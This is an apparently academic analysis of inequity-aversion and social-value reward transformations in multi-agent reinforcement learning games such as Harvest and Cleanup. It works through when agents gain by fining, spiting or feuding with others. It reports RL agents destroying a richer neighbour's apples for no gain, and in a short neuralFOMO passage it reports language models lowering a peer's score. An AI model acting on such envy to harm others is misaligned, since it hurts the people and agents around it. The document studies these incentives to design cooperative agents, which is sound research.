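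The threshold α/(1 + α) does not apply here, because the hit puts B behind. Most of the damage is far more than is needed to close the gap, and only β discourages that excess. Firing breaks even when 1 + 45β = 20, so β would have to be 19/45, or about 0.42, to stop it. Fehr and Schmidt assumed values of 0, 0.25 and 0.6 for people, and only 0.6 is high enough. With β at 0.05, A gains by firing whenever it is more than 0.68 behind, which is less than one apple.

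B is now 45 behind, so not firing gives it −225. If it fires back, the smoothed rewards become −49 for A and −45 for B, and B gets −1.2. The second shot is worth far more to B than the first was to A. It also leaves A 4 behind again, with the same reason to fire as at the start, and each agent has lost 51. Decay would close the gap slowly. At d = 0.9, a fine of 50 takes 38 steps to shrink below 1.

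This one-step calculation leaves out retaliation, which gives an agent that learns to expect it a reason not to harm others. Hughes and colleagues suggest that this expectation keeps agents that fine others from fining one another. It does not always prevent harm. In a seven-agent harvesting game, Mohamed and colleagues' inequity-averse agents ended training with a collective return of −1,935.

A larger group weakens the immediate incentive to fire. Suppose A has 2 and all four others have 6. Holding fire still gives −20, because A is 4 behind each of them. If A hits one, it closes that gap but falls 1 further behind the other three, and gets −20.3. Holding fire is therefore slightly better over a single step. But 1 of that 20.3 is a one-off loss from firing, and the inequity penalties have fallen by about 0.7. They are lower on the next step too, though decay makes the reduction a little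 smaller. With d = 0.9, the total reduction over the two steps exceeds the 1 lost by firing.

### The angle penalty

McKee and colleagues also call their transformation SVO, but it works quite differently from the linear formula. It compares the target with an angle calculated from the agents' smoothed rewards:

observed angle = arctan(others' mean reward / own reward)

transformed reward = own reward − w × |target angle − observed angle|

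The strength w was 0.2 in HarvestPatch and 0.1 in Cleanup. When rewards are positive, the observed angle rises as the others earn more and falls as the agent earns more. The agent gains from the others earning more if the angle is below the target, and from their earning less if it is above.

Suppose an agent with a target angle of 45° has a smoothed reward of 4, while the others in its group average 8. Its observed angle is 63°, which is 18° too high. If the others' average fell to 4, the angle would be 45° and the penalty would disappear. Linear SVO at 45° would give this agent a positive weight on the others' reward whatever they had. Under the angle penalty, that weight is negative because the others are ahead, so the agent has a form of envy even though it is labelled "prosocial".

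An agent becomes envious when the others' mean reward divided by its own exceeds the tangent of its target angle. At 45° this happens as soon as the others are ahead. At 75° they would need 3.7 times as much as the agent, and at 90° it never happens while rewards are positive. At 0° it happens whenever the others have any reward, which is why even the agents labelled selfish had a slight incentive to reduce what others earned. McKee and colleagues restricted their targets to between 0° and 90°, which would keep the weight on others' reward positive in the linear formula but does not do so here.

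The incentive is weak in any one step. If the angle is in radians, as the arctangent function returns it in most software, the 45° agent's penalty is 0.2 × 0.32, or about 0.064. Even with the whole penalty removed, the agent would need 16 steps to make up for a loss of 1 in reward. The unit is important to check when reimplementing the formula, because using degrees would make the social term 57 times as strong.

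A fine would also be far too large in this example. In a group of five, it would lower the others' mean from 8 to −4.5 and the agent's own reward from 4 to 3, moving the observed angle to −56°, much further from 45° than before. If the others averaged 16, the same fine would bring the angle from 76° to 49°, and the agent would recover its loss in about 11 steps if the angle stayed there. An agent with this reward therefore has more reason to take apples from neighbours that are slightly ahead than to fine them, and some reason to fine them when they are far ahead.

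The angle depends on the ratio of rewards, not their size. Rewards of 40 and 80 give the same 63° as 4 and 8, but each apple then changes the angle only a tenth as much, so the incentive to harm weakens as everyone earns more. If the map is bare and nobody earns anything for a while, all the smoothed rewards shrink at the same rate and the angle stays the same. An agent with the angle penalty therefore keeps its full incentive to lower the others' standing. Under inequity aversion, the gap between rewards would shrink, and the penalty would shrink with it.

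Negative rewards cause a further problem, and the fining beam makes them common early in training. The arctangent of a ratio is −45° both for an agent with a reward of −4 among others with 4 and for an agent with 4 among others with −4, though the first agent is behind and the second is ahead. The two-argument arctangent, available in most programming languages, gives different angles for the two cases. A designer should check which version the code uses before interpreting how fined agents behave.

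### Signs and conditions compared

The table gives the two-agent thresholds for a single step, where c is the reward the agent loses, m is the reward the other agent loses and g is any reward the agent gains. It assumes that the agent still gains from its own reward. For inequity aversion, the thresholds hold only while the same agent stays ahead. Smoothing the rewards doesn't change the signs, but it has the same effect as increasing α and β.

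| Transformation | Weight on the other's reward | When harm at a cost pays | When harm for a gain pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward mixing, giving share s | Positive | Never | m < g(1 − s)/s |
| Linear SVO, between 0° and 90° | Positive | Never | m < g/tan θ |
| Linear SVO, 0° | Zero | Never | Always |
| Linear SVO, between −90° and 0° | Negative, whoever is ahead | c/m < tan of the angle without its minus sign | Always |
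| Inequity aversion, agent behind | Negative | c/m < α/(1 + α) | Always |
| Inequity aversion, agent ahead | Positive | Never | m < g(1 − β)/β |
| Angle penalty, observed angle above target | Negative | The fall in the penalty is worth more than c | Always, unless the angle overshoots the target |
| Angle penalty, observed angle below target | Positive | Never | g is worth more than the rise in the penalty |

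## Penalising an agent for being ahead of others

An agent with advantageous inequity aversion loses transformed reward at every step where its smoothed reward is higher than another agent's, and the parameter β sets how much. Hughes and colleagues tested this penalty separately from the penalty for being behind, and found that it helped cooperation far more in Cleanup than in Harvest.

### What a learner gets from the penalty

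Suppose agent A has stayed in the orchard in Cleanup and has a smoothed reward of 10, while each of the other four has 2. With β at 0.05, A loses 0.05 × 8 = 0.4 on that step and keeps losing reward until the gap closes. A can wait for the gap to decay or help the others catch up. Cleaning the river helps them because more apples grow and the others eat some. Hughes and colleagues argue that agents will soon discover by trial and error that cleaning is the fastest way to reduce the penalty.

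The penalty favours cleaning more strongly when smoothed rewards decay more slowly. With a decay factor of 0.9, and as long as A stays ahead of everyone, each apple A eats adds 0.5 to its transformed reward over time, and each apple another agent eats adds 0.125. A gains by cleaning instead of eating if the others get more than four extra apples for each one it gives up. With a decay factor of 0.95, A's own apples add nothing and each apple another agent eats adds 0.25, so A gains by cleaning instead of eating whenever the others get any extra apples as a result.

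The penalty's timing also matters. It starts as soon as a free rider pulls ahead, whereas the shortage that the free rider helps to cause comes long after it has eaten. Hughes and colleagues compare the penalty to an early warning system.

However, the penalty ends when A no longer leads anyone, and A's weight on the others' reward then drops to zero. An agent that cleans all day and hardly eats therefore gets no incentive from β to keep cleaning. It will continue only if it is sometimes ahead of another agent, or if it eats enough of the extra apples itself.

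### Two regular cleaners in Cleanup

Hughes and colleagues trained groups of five agents with A3C, a method that learns to predict future reward and strengthens actions that turn out better than predicted. In Cleanup, selfish A3C agents failed to keep the river clean. When all five agents had the penalty for being ahead, two of them cleaned regularly and removed large amounts of waste. Collective return was much higher, and the group did not lose a large part of its harvest to fines, unlike the agents averse to being behind in Harvest. The penalty for being behind did not improve results in Cleanup. It can lead agents to fine free riders, but a fine does not make cleaning itself more rewarding.

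In a further experiment, Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalty for being ahead, and its benefit disappeared. This supports their view that the penalty works by giving agents prompt feedback on which behaviour to change. If it worked just by making apples less valuable to whoever had the most, a delay should have mattered less.

Agents can also reduce a lead by eating less, which leaves the river as dirty as before. Wei, Ogura and colleagues saw something like this in pairs of agents with both inequity penalties (*Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, 2022). The pairs played a harder version of Cleanup, in which the cleaning beam failed half the time. Inequity-averse pairs shared reward more equally than selfish pairs (0.60 against 0.34 on the equality measure) but cleaned no more often. Wei and colleagues concluded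 that the free rider was mostly leaving apples for the cleaner instead of helping to clean. Both agents cleaned regularly in two of the ten inequity-averse runs and in none of the selfish ones.

Smoothed rewards may be part of the problem, because they don't count apples that are about to grow for a cleaner. Mohamed and colleagues added expected future rewards to the comparison, and had agents estimate one another's rewards instead of observing them. In groups of five, each agent then did about a fifth of the cleaning and ate about a fifth of the apples. The poorest agent earned more than twice as much as the poorest agent under Hughes and colleagues' formula.

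These agents could see the whole map, though. When Mohamed and colleagues gave them the usual 15-by-15 window, the same correction made cooperation collapse. Each agent estimated the others' prospects while seeing a different part of the map, and reacted to leads that did not exist.

### A small effect in Harvest

In Harvest, groups in which all five agents had the penalty did only slightly better than selfish groups. They ate a few more apples, spread the harvest over more of the episode and had a slightly higher collective return.

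Hughes and colleagues explain this by what cooperation requires in each game. In Cleanup an agent has to take actions that feed the others, while in Harvest it has to hold back at the right moments. An agent in Harvest may be ahead because it stripped a cluster of apples, or because it was standing beside a dense cluster and harvested it carefully. The layout of the apples also changes quickly, so being ahead is an unreliable sign of overharvesting.

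Agents can also strip the map of apples at the same speed, leaving no one with a lead to penalise. Wei and colleagues' selfish pairs left hardly any apples in Harvest, yet scored 0.99 for equality. Inequity-averse pairs earned slightly less than selfish ones, 0.43 per step against 0.49, although this comparison used only one random seed.

### Giving apples away

Cleaning can benefit the cleaner, so Cleanup doesn't show whether agents will help others when doing so lowers their own reward. Hughes and colleagues tested this with two variants of Take apples in which the button gives the other player apples instead of taking them away.

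In Give apples, the player on the left starts with twice as many apples as the other and can press a button that adds apples to the other's room without reducing its own supply. In Dictate apples, the left player starts with all the apples, and pressing the button sends all its uneaten apples to the other room. Dictate apples resembles the dictator game from economics, in which one person decides how much of a sum of money to give to an anonymous stranger. Most people give between 10% and 50%.

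Selfish agents did not press the button in either game. Agents penalised for being ahead pressed it significantly more often in both, even in Dictate apples, where pressing could only lower their own game reward. The other player could not return the favour or retaliate, so these agents were not pressing it to get better treatment.

Dictate apples also shows how much smoothing strengthens the penalty. In Fehr and Schmidt's original formula, a person who is ahead gains by handing over one apple only if β is above 0.5, because the giver loses 1 and the gap narrows by 2. That threshold is ten times the β of 0.05 that worked best for Hughes and colleagues. With smoothed rewards and a decay factor of 0.9, the penalty from a β of 0.05 accumulates to the equivalent of a β of 0.5, so an agent would be roughly indifferent to giving. With slower decay, it would gain by giving.

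### Why most of the group needs the penalty

The penalty worked in Cleanup only when a large proportion of the group had it. Hughes and colleagues give a simple argument for why numbers matter. Suppose that in the short term a defector earns d and a cooperator earns a smaller amount, c. If a share p of a large group cooperates, each defector is ahead of the group average by p(d − c), and its penalty is βp(d − c). Defecting stops paying when this exceeds d − c, which happens when

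βp > 1

Here β means the total strength of the penalty after smoothing. When β is 2, defecting stops being an agent's better choice once more than half of the group cooperates. When β is 1 or less, defecting is always the better choice. A strong enough penalty can therefore sustain cooperation once enough agents cooperate, but it does little to get cooperation started. Hughes and colleagues think this is another reason for the difference between their games, because early learning produces several cooperators in Cleanup, whereas agents in Harvest learn to defect first.

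The Prisoner's Dilemma gives a similar result. *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (2026) applies separate weights for guilt (β) and envy to the game's payoffs. Before weighting, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and the other player gets 0. Guilt reduces the lone defector's payoff to 4(1 − β), which is less than the 3 it would get by cooperating if β is above 0.25. If the other player defects, β has no effect, and the player still gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. A β above 0.25 therefore removes greed as a motive for defecting but not fear of being exploited, so each player does best by matching what it expects the other to do.

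Hughes and colleagues call their agents "quite exploitable" because they cooperate only when the whole group shares the preference. Cooperation could fail in a mixed group for two reasons. Selfish members might exploit the cleaners by benefiting from their work without helping. Or the agents penalised for being ahead might fall behind, lose their incentive to clean and stop, which would leave everyone with low returns. A designer can tell these apart by comparing the returns of selfish and inequity-averse members of the same group.

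*Co-evolution of Social and Non-Social Guilt* (Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han, 2023) shows how exploitation could happen. Its agents copy the strategies of more successful agents rather than learning from rewards. They play ten rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each agent 1, mutual defection gives 0, defecting against a cooperator gives 2 and cooperating with a defector gives −1. One type of agent defects once, loses some payoff as a guilt penalty and cooperates from then on. Against a constant defector, it ends up with −9 minus the guilt penalty, while the defector gets 18. Another type takes the penalty and changes its behaviour only if its partner shows guilt too. Against the same defector it keeps defecting, so both get 0, except that it loses some payoff for checking whether its partner feels guilt.

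In populations where any agent could meet any other, guilt survived only if it was conditional and checking on the partner reduced an agent's payoff very little. When agents interacted only with their neighbours on a network, unconditional guilt could also survive, because agents with guilt formed clusters that protected them from defectors.

Guilt in this model is a response to defecting rather than to being ahead. The penalty set by β is closer to unconditional guilt, because it depends only on what each agent has earned. For a given lead, the penalty is the same whether the agent behind is an unlucky free rider or a hard-working cleaner. A designer could try penalising an agent only for being ahead of those that have recently cleaned, which would give free riders less to exploit.

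### Setting the size of the penalty

Hughes and colleagues chose their β of 0.05 by trying a range of values. Mohamed and colleagues tuned the same formula in Cleanup for agents that observed one another's true rewards. They chose a weak penalty for being ahead because groups with a strong penalty harvested nothing in any tuning run.

In *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, Mehta and Shah (2026) instead set the size of a guilt penalty from human data. In the existing dataset they used, 40 people chose between a safe payoff and a lottery with two equally likely outcomes, sometimes for themselves alone and sometimes for a partner as well. Every few trials, they rated their happiness from 0 to 100. After a partner's bad outcome, participants' happiness fell further if they had made the choice themselves than if the partner had. Mehta and Shah estimated this difference at 1.118 points and used that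 number as the weight of the penalty.

They then trained two agents that took turns choosing for both. After a risky choice, the chooser lost the weight multiplied by the amount by which its partner's payoff fell short of the lottery's average. They compared the human-derived weight with three others:

| Weight | Safe choices | Total return |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.1% | 22.7 |
| 0.5 | 15.0% | 20.4 |
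| 1 | 39.8% | 20.1 |
| 1.118 | 45.9% | 18.4 |

People choosing for themselves and a partner took the safe option 48.4% of the time, and the human-derived weight came closest to that rate. This is weak evidence that the method works. The estimate of 1.118 has a standard error of 7.39 and a p-value of 0.44, so the data are compatible with no guilt effect. The units also don't match, because the weight was estimated in points of happiness per bad outcome but used as units of reward per unit of shortfall. If the participants had rated their happiness from 0 to 10, the same feelings would have produced a weight of about 0.11, and the agents would probably have behaved almost selfishly. Safe choices rose with every increase in the weight, so a slightly higher number picked at random might have matched people just as well. Mehta and Shah trained each version with only one random seed.

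Their penalty applies only when an agent's own choice has turned out badly for its partner, whereas β penalises an agent for any lead, including one that harmed nobody.

### Less harm, or less need for it?

Under this formula, an agent that is ahead has good reason not to fine anyone. If A leads all four others and hits one of them, its lead over the target grows by 49 and its lead over each of the other three shrinks by 1. With β at 0.05, the penalty rises by 0.05 × 46/4 = 0.575 per step, or 5.75 in total with a decay factor of 0.9. A also loses 1 for firing, so the hit reduces its reward by 6.75, compared with 1 for a selfish agent.

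But selfish agents tend to stop fining anyway. In Wei and colleagues' Cleanup runs, both selfish and inequity-averse agents quickly learned not to fire the punishment beam. So if agents penalised for being ahead rarely fine others, that is not evidence that the penalty stopped them. Hughes and colleagues did not report how often each type of agent fined others. Their Cleanup result shows that a group can cooperate without relying on fines, but not whether the same agents would refrain from fining if it brought them more apples.

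The button games do not settle this either. In Give apples and Dictate apples, the button can only help the other player. In Take apples, the button does harm, but it belongs to the player that starts with fewer apples, so that player has no lead to penalise. A better test would put the harmful button in the richer player's room and give that player a few apples for pressing it.

The coin game comes closer, because an agent there gains 1 by taking a coin of its partner's colour and the partner loses 2. Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, trained agents on it with a β of 0.1 and an α of 0.05. When two such agents are level, an agent that takes a coin of its own colour gets about 0.08 in transformed reward, counting the later penalties for being ahead. Taking a coin of its partner's colour is worth about −1.8, because it opens a gap of 3. A selfish agent would value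 both coins at 1.

Demir and colleagues tested this in a version of the game where one agent earned 1.5 per coin and the other 0.5. Selfish agents took coins of both colours indiscriminately. Inequity-averse agents learned to leave some of each other's coins alone, so here the penalties reduced a harm that earned the agents reward. Demir and colleagues did not vary β alone, but β probably caused the reduction, since α makes taking the partner's coins more attractive to an agent that is behind.

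The improvement was limited, especially for the higher earner. If both agents collect the same number of coins, all of them their own, that agent earns three times as much as its partner and is still penalised, although it has harmed nobody. Demir and colleagues therefore rescaled each agent's smoothed reward using the lowest and highest values it had reached so far, and gave the two agents penalties of different strengths. With these changes, both agents learned to collect only their own coins.

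## Penalising an agent for being behind others

Disadvantageous inequity aversion penalises an agent for earning less than others, by an amount that depends on α. The agent can reduce this penalty by earning more or by making the agents ahead of it earn less. In Harvest, Hughes and colleagues found that agents with the penalty fined others, and that their groups harvested more sustainably. In another game, the same penalty led agents to destroy a neighbour's apples although nobody could benefit.

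### How falling behind leads to a fine

Suppose five agents in Harvest all have a smoothed reward of zero, and agent B then eats an apple on each of five successive steps. With a decay factor of 0.9, B's smoothed reward rises to 4.1. If agent A has an α of 5 and no penalty for being ahead, its transformed reward on the fifth step is reduced by 5 × 4.1 / 4 = 5.1. If no agent receives any further reward, A's losses from that step onward total about 51 as B's smoothed reward decays.

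If A hits B with the fining beam, B loses 50 and its lead disappears on the same step. A loses 1 by firing, which also puts A 1 behind each of the other three agents. In total, firing reduces A's transformed reward by about 38.5 over time, so firing is the better choice.

If B stops eating, its lead shrinks by a tenth on every step, and after three steps it is too small to be worth a fine. A therefore has a reason to fine B just after a burst of eating, but little reason later. This timing helps in Harvest, because agents learn much more easily from a fine that arrives within a step or two of the eating than from a shortage of apples much later. Hughes and colleagues compare this process to operant conditioning, in which an animal's behaviour changes because a reward or punishment follows it.

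### One envious agent in five

In Harvest, Hughes and colleagues got a much larger improvement from the penalty for being behind than from the penalty for being ahead. Groups with the penalty for being behind ate more apples than selfish groups, spread the harvest over more of the episode and had a higher collective return. One agent with this penalty was enough to make a group of five harvest sustainably when the other four were selfish.

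One agent with this penalty is enough because the selfish agents don't have to care about inequality to respond to a fine, which reduces the game reward they already train on. A fine takes away the value of 50 apples, so a 2% chance of being fined for eating an apple cancels the gain from eating it. The penalty for being ahead doesn't affect selfish agents in this way, so most of the group needed to have it.

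When Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalty for being behind, so that it no longer coincided with over-eating, the agents did not develop effective policing. This is good evidence that prompt fines matter, but weaker evidence that agents fined over-eaters in particular, since careful agents also move ahead just after they eat.

Hughes and colleagues report that groups lost huge amounts of reward to fines, as people do in similar laboratory experiments. A group needed 51 extra apples from better regrowth to make up for each hit. The groups' collective return still exceeded that of selfish groups, but they would have kept all the extra apples if they had shown the same restraint without fines.

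The published results are group totals, so they do not show whether the envious agent itself benefited overall. It may have, because if the others learned to keep away from it, it would have had more apples to itself. Its fines would then count as instrumental harm. Selfish agents could have gained the same benefit in the same game but did not learn to. A plausible reason is that each fine reduces the agent's own reward by 1 and brings nothing in return until the others have learned to respond. The penalty for being behind makes firing rewarding during that period.

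### Which agents get hit

Hughes and colleagues' theoretical argument for this penalty starts in the same way as their argument for the penalty for being ahead, with a share p of cooperators earning c each and defectors earning more, d. Each cooperator is then behind the group average by (1 − p)(d − c). Cooperators lose some multiple of this gap, k₁, because they are averse to being behind. They also fine defectors, who lose a different multiple of it, k₂. Rearranging the equations, cooperating is the better choice when

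(k₂ − k₁)(1 − p) > 1

If k₂ − k₁ is 2, an agent does better by cooperating until half the group cooperates, and after that it does better by defecting. So the penalty for being behind can start cooperation in a group where nobody cooperates, which the penalty for being ahead cannot do. But its effect weakens as cooperation spreads, because cooperators are no longer far behind the average.

The supplement that contains this argument also swaps α and β. Using the recommended α of 5 with the supplement's definition would give agents a very large penalty for being ahead.

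The argument works only if k₂ is larger than k₁, which requires the fines to fall mainly on defectors. Hughes and colleagues assume this and give two reasons to expect it. An agent that avoids a policing agent may be cooperating by doing so, because it leaves apples uneaten, and policing agents have reason not to hit one another, because the victim might retaliate. The paper links to a video of the policing but does not report how often the envious agent hit defectors and how often it hit cooperators.

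Without that count, another explanation fits the results about as well. The fines might keep every other agent, careful or greedy, out of part of the map, and the apples there might regrow because fewer agents are eating them. The time-out beam had this effect in the commons game that Harvest is based on. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by logging hits and comparing how often the envious agent hits careful and greedy neighbours that are equally far ahead of it.

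### No benefit in Cleanup

Hughes and colleagues give a second reason why this penalty failed in Cleanup, besides the fact that fines don't make cleaning rewarding. Policing can only help once it emerges, and they think early defectors trigger it in Harvest but early cooperators don't trigger it in Cleanup.

The formula also discourages cleaning directly. Suppose a cleaner is behind all four of the others, with an α of 5 and a decay factor of 0.9. Every extra apple that another agent eats takes 12.5 from the cleaner's transformed reward over time, while every apple the cleaner eats adds 51. Cleaning then raises the cleaner's transformed reward only if it eats at least a fifth of the extra apples itself. That is an equal share in a group of five, but it is hard to get when the cleaner has to walk back from the river and the others are already in the orchard. A selfish agent would gain from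 any share large enough to make up for the time it spent cleaning.

Envy has a similar effect in the Prisoner's Dilemma of *Social Preferences and Cooperation*, where players cannot fine each other. A player that cooperates with a defector gets nothing and also loses 4α for being behind. Without envy, a player with a β of 0.5 does better by cooperating if it thinks the other will cooperate with a probability above 1/2. With an α of 1, that probability has to be above 5/6. Envy gives a player more to lose from being exploited, so a player that cannot punish has more reason to defect first.

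### Harm with nothing to gain

In Take apples, an agent can press a button to destroy a richer neighbour's uneaten apples. Selfish agents did not press it, but Hughes and colleagues' agents that were penalised for being behind did, although they gained no apples by doing so.

This is gratuitous harm rather than punishment, because the richer player had done nothing except start with more. Pressing the button doesn't reduce the agent's own reward, so any α above zero makes pressing worthwhile while the other player is ahead or about to be. The penalty for being behind is zero whether the two players split the reward equally or the other player is left with nothing, so it gives the agent no reason to prefer the equal split.

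In Harvest, the fines also protected apples, so the agents' motive was unclear. In Take apples, the penalty for being behind was enough alone to make an agent destroy what another had. That is spite under the definition used here, although it appears only when the agent is behind. A designer who sees an agent police others usefully in one game therefore can't assume that it will leave them alone in a game where policing has no use.

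*neuralFOMO* (2025) tested eight language models for similar behaviour by having them allocate points between themselves and a peer. With a fixed gap between the payoffs, Llama-4-Maverick tended to favour its own score and reduce its peer's. It pursued its own gain more aggressively when it was behind, then settled on a balanced option. Mistral-Small-3.2-24B cooperated throughout and had the lowest envy scores. These choices are weaker evidence of envy than a button press by an agent whose reward formula is known, because a language model might also lower a peer's score if it has taken the task for a contest.

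### Is the policing worth it?

The best argument for the penalty is that it works when most of the group is selfish. A designer who controls one agent in five can't make the others averse to being ahead, but can give that one agent a reason to fine them. Free riders also find this agent harder to exploit, because it fines them for being ahead. The agent doesn't need a theory of how the others learn. It fines them because doing so immediately improves its own transformed reward, and they adjust in response.

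However, the penalty gives the agent a reason to harm any agent that is ahead, whether that agent got ahead through over-eating, luck, skill or a good starting position. The negative weight on others' reward also applies to every kind of harm, not only fines. An envious agent that eats the last apple of a cluster gains from the apple itself, and gains again because its richer neighbours will get no apples from that cluster later. In Hughes and colleagues' experiment, policing evidently outweighed this incentive, but it might not in a game with a weaker beam.

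Penalising an agent for being behind others may also lead to feuds. Mohamed and colleagues report an average return of −1,935 for inequity-averse groups of seven, compared with 211 for selfish groups, and describe agents that almost stopped harvesting or fired at one another. The 95% interval over eight runs was ±4,576, which is almost exactly what would result if seven runs ended near zero and one ended near −15,500. That one run would have had about 300 hits per episode. If this reading is right, most groups trained this way would look merely unproductive, and a designer who trained only two or three might never see a feud.

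Groups of nine did far worse, averaging −12,818. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that each agent in a larger group has more others to fall behind, but they did not isolate the cause. Groups of nine that valued the others' gains and had no aversion to inequality also ended with negative returns, so envy can't be the whole explanation.

These results can be reconciled with Hughes and colleagues' single policing agent. Envious agents gain by firing back after a fine and selfish ones don't, so giving one agent the penalty for being behind produces fines, while giving it to every agent also produces retaliation. The two experiments also differ in other ways, including the learning method, group size and how much of the map each agent could see. Still, a designer who wants the policing would do well to start with one envious agent and add others only after checking for retaliation.

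A weaker penalty may also help. One of Mohamed and colleagues' variants had a lower penalty for being behind, and its groups of seven kept harvesting, with an average return of 271. That variant also estimated the others' rewards and counted expected future rewards, so the weaker penalty may not be the only cause of this result.

### Gaps that nobody caused

So far, every agent has earned the same reward for an apple. Demir and colleagues used a version of Harvest with ten agents, in which five earned 0.5 per apple and five earned 1.5. If all ten eat at the same rate, the high earners have three times the smoothed reward of the low earners. The low earners then receive a penalty at every step, although no agent has taken more than its share.

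Demir and colleagues warn that this gives the poorer agents a reason to defect. In their version of Harvest, agents can fire a beam that puts the target in time-out for 25 steps. If the target's smoothed reward keeps decaying during the time-out, only about 6% of it is left when the target returns, given the decay rate they used. A time-out can therefore erase a lead almost as completely as a fine, though more slowly.

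Demir and colleagues trained each type of group ten times, with an α of 3 and a β of 0.05. In selfish groups, everyone over-harvested and the low earners fired more than the high earners. In groups with the inequity penalties, the low earners stopped moving altogether, and the high earners collected the remaining apples. Demir and colleagues attributed this to the heavy penalty on the low earners.

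For a low earner that is behind all five high earners, eating one more apple adds about 8 to its transformed reward over time, far more than the 0.5 a selfish agent would get, so the formula does not reward giving up. More likely, the agents failed to learn this because they were losing reward on every step whatever they did. An envious agent that fires at nobody may therefore have stopped learning, and a low count of hits cannot distinguish it from an agent that has learned not to fire.

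Agents showed clearer signs of targeting when trained with McKee and colleagues' angle penalty at a target of 45°, which also makes agents envious of those ahead. Low and high earners fired equally often, but the high earners spent more time out of play. Demir and colleagues conclude that the low earners were aiming at the high earners, since removing them narrowed the earnings gap. That fits the incentive, but the high earners could also have been hitting one another, and a record of who hit whom would show which happened.

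Demir and colleagues use an example with two prisoners to explain what is wrong with comparing raw rewards. The first faces between 0 and 3 years. The second faces between 5 and 8, because an earlier conviction adds five years to any sentence. If the second betrays the first, who stays silent, the second serves 5 years and the first serves 3. The betrayer is still behind, so a penalty for being behind would apply to the betrayer, as if it were the one wronged.

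In Harvest they tested the rescaling and the separate penalty strengths from their coin game together with a third repair, local comparison:

- The rescaling runs from 0 at an agent's own lowest value to 1 at its highest. On this scale, each prisoner scores 1 for betraying a silent partner and 0.67 when both stay silent, so the earlier conviction no longer matters.
- The multiplier for both inequity penalties was 4 for low earners and 6 for high earners, on the grounds that agents with more influence should meet a higher standard.
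- Agents compare themselves using what they can see. They update their estimate for any agent in view, and for the rest they copy the most recent estimate held by an agent in view.

With these changes, both types of agent kept harvesting, fired less and spent less time out of play than under ordinary inequity aversion. The changes were made together, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. The second change is also an odd way to make influential agents more considerate, because it strengthens their aversion to being behind by the same factor as their aversion to being ahead. This gives them more reason to harm anyone who overtakes them.

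The rescaling can also hide gaps that another agent caused. Suppose rivals keep driving an agent away from the apples, so that its smoothed reward never exceeds 2. When it reaches 2 it scores 1, the same as a rival at its own peak of 10. The fining beam would shrink differences in harvesting too, because one hit could set an agent's lowest value at about −50. If its highest was 10, every smoothed reward from 0 to 10 would then score between 0.83 and 1. Demir and colleagues' time-out beam avoids this problem, but a designer who adds the rescaling to the original Harvest would face it.

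### Weighting others by their impact

*Environmental-Impact Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Alamiyan-Harandi and Ramazi, 2023) had earlier tried to make the comparison fairer by accounting for what each agent had done to the environment. It multiplied every other agent's smoothed reward by an impact score between 0 and 1 before comparing it with the agent's own.

To calculate the score, each agent trains a network to predict the main features of its next observation from its current observation and every agent's actions. The network then predicts again with one agent's input removed. The more the two predictions differ, the greater that agent's impact. In Cleanup, agents that clean the river have the most impact, and agents that walk around without collecting anything have the least.

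Scaling down the reward of an agent that contributes little suits the penalty for being ahead, because the others then appear further ahead of that agent and have more reason to change their own behaviour. With this scaling, five agents with the penalty earned an average of 663 in Cleanup, compared with 432 under ordinary inequity aversion and 484 for selfish agents. In Harvest, groups of four earned 686, 495 and 622 respectively. Ordinary inequity aversion did worse than selfishness in both games, although Alamiyan-Harandi and Ramazi did not tune its settings.

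When an agent is penalised for being behind others, weighting their rewards by impact can lead it to fine the wrong agent. Suppose agent A has a smoothed reward of 4, while a cleaner and a free rider each have 6. If the cleaner's impact is 1 and the free rider's is 0.3, A compares its 4 with 6 for the cleaner and 1.8 for the free rider. A appears to be behind only the cleaner, so if it fines anyone, it will fine the cleaner. This happens because the impact score measures how much an agent changes the environment, not whether the change is good. The weighting might work better in Harvest, because stripping a cluster is also a large change.

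Alamiyan-Harandi and Ramazi also trained agents with an α of 5 in Harvest, but their table of results covers only agents averse to being ahead. In the recordings they watched of trained agents in Cleanup, no agent used the fining beam. Those agents had an α of zero and no reason to use it, so the recordings don't show how a positive α would affect punishment.

### Punishing harmful actions instead of leads

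Tang and colleagues' agents punish others for actions that reduce the punisher's own game reward, regardless of how much the other agent has earned.

To identify which actions count as defection, each agent trains a second network before it learns its main policy. The network takes the agent's view and the other agents' current actions as input, and assigns a probability to each action a particular neighbour could take. Training raises the probability of actions that leave the agent with less reward. An action counts as defection if its probability is higher than it would be if all actions were equally likely.

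The same probabilities determine how hard an agent punishes. Suppose a neighbour has five possible actions, and the network gives one of them a probability of 0.5 and another 0.3. Both exceed 0.2, so both count as defection. The agent gives the full punishment for the first and 60% of it (0.3 / 0.5) for the second. In a contribution game, agents gave the full punishment for contributing nothing, 79% for contributing a tenth, 70% for contributing a fifth and none for contributing everything.

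How often an agent punishes depends on whether punishment has been working. It starts by punishing every defection it sees. It then divides play into blocks of time and checks whether the neighbour defected less in each block than before. If its record covers only the last ten blocks and six of them showed no improvement, it punishes only 40% of defections. Against a neighbour that never changes, the rate falls towards zero.

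An envious agent's penalty depends on how far ahead its rival is, so it has as much reason to fine a rival that has ignored many fines as one that might change its behaviour after the first. By contrast, an agent like Tang and colleagues' should leave the richer player alone in Take apples, because nothing that player does reduces the agent's reward.

In tests against fixed opponents, the agents spared constant cooperators and punished constant defectors often at first, then less. Removing the adjustment made almost no difference when these agents played each other, since they soon stopped defecting, but the unadjusted agents kept punishing constant defectors at a high rate. Choosing the right actions to punish mattered much more. When an untrained network replaced the trained one, total reward fell from 24.6 to about zero in the coin game and from 439 to 61 in the berry-picking game.

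Accurate punishment can also be mild. In a contribution game with five players, a player gains 0.4 by keeping its endowment of 1. Tang and colleagues calculate that a fine of just over 0.1 from each of the other four would remove that gain. In practice, full cooperation needed fines of 0.3, or 0.2 when punishers gave up little reward to impose them. The reported totals for the other games leave out fines and the reward given up to impose them, so they can't be compared directly with the collective returns from Harvest.

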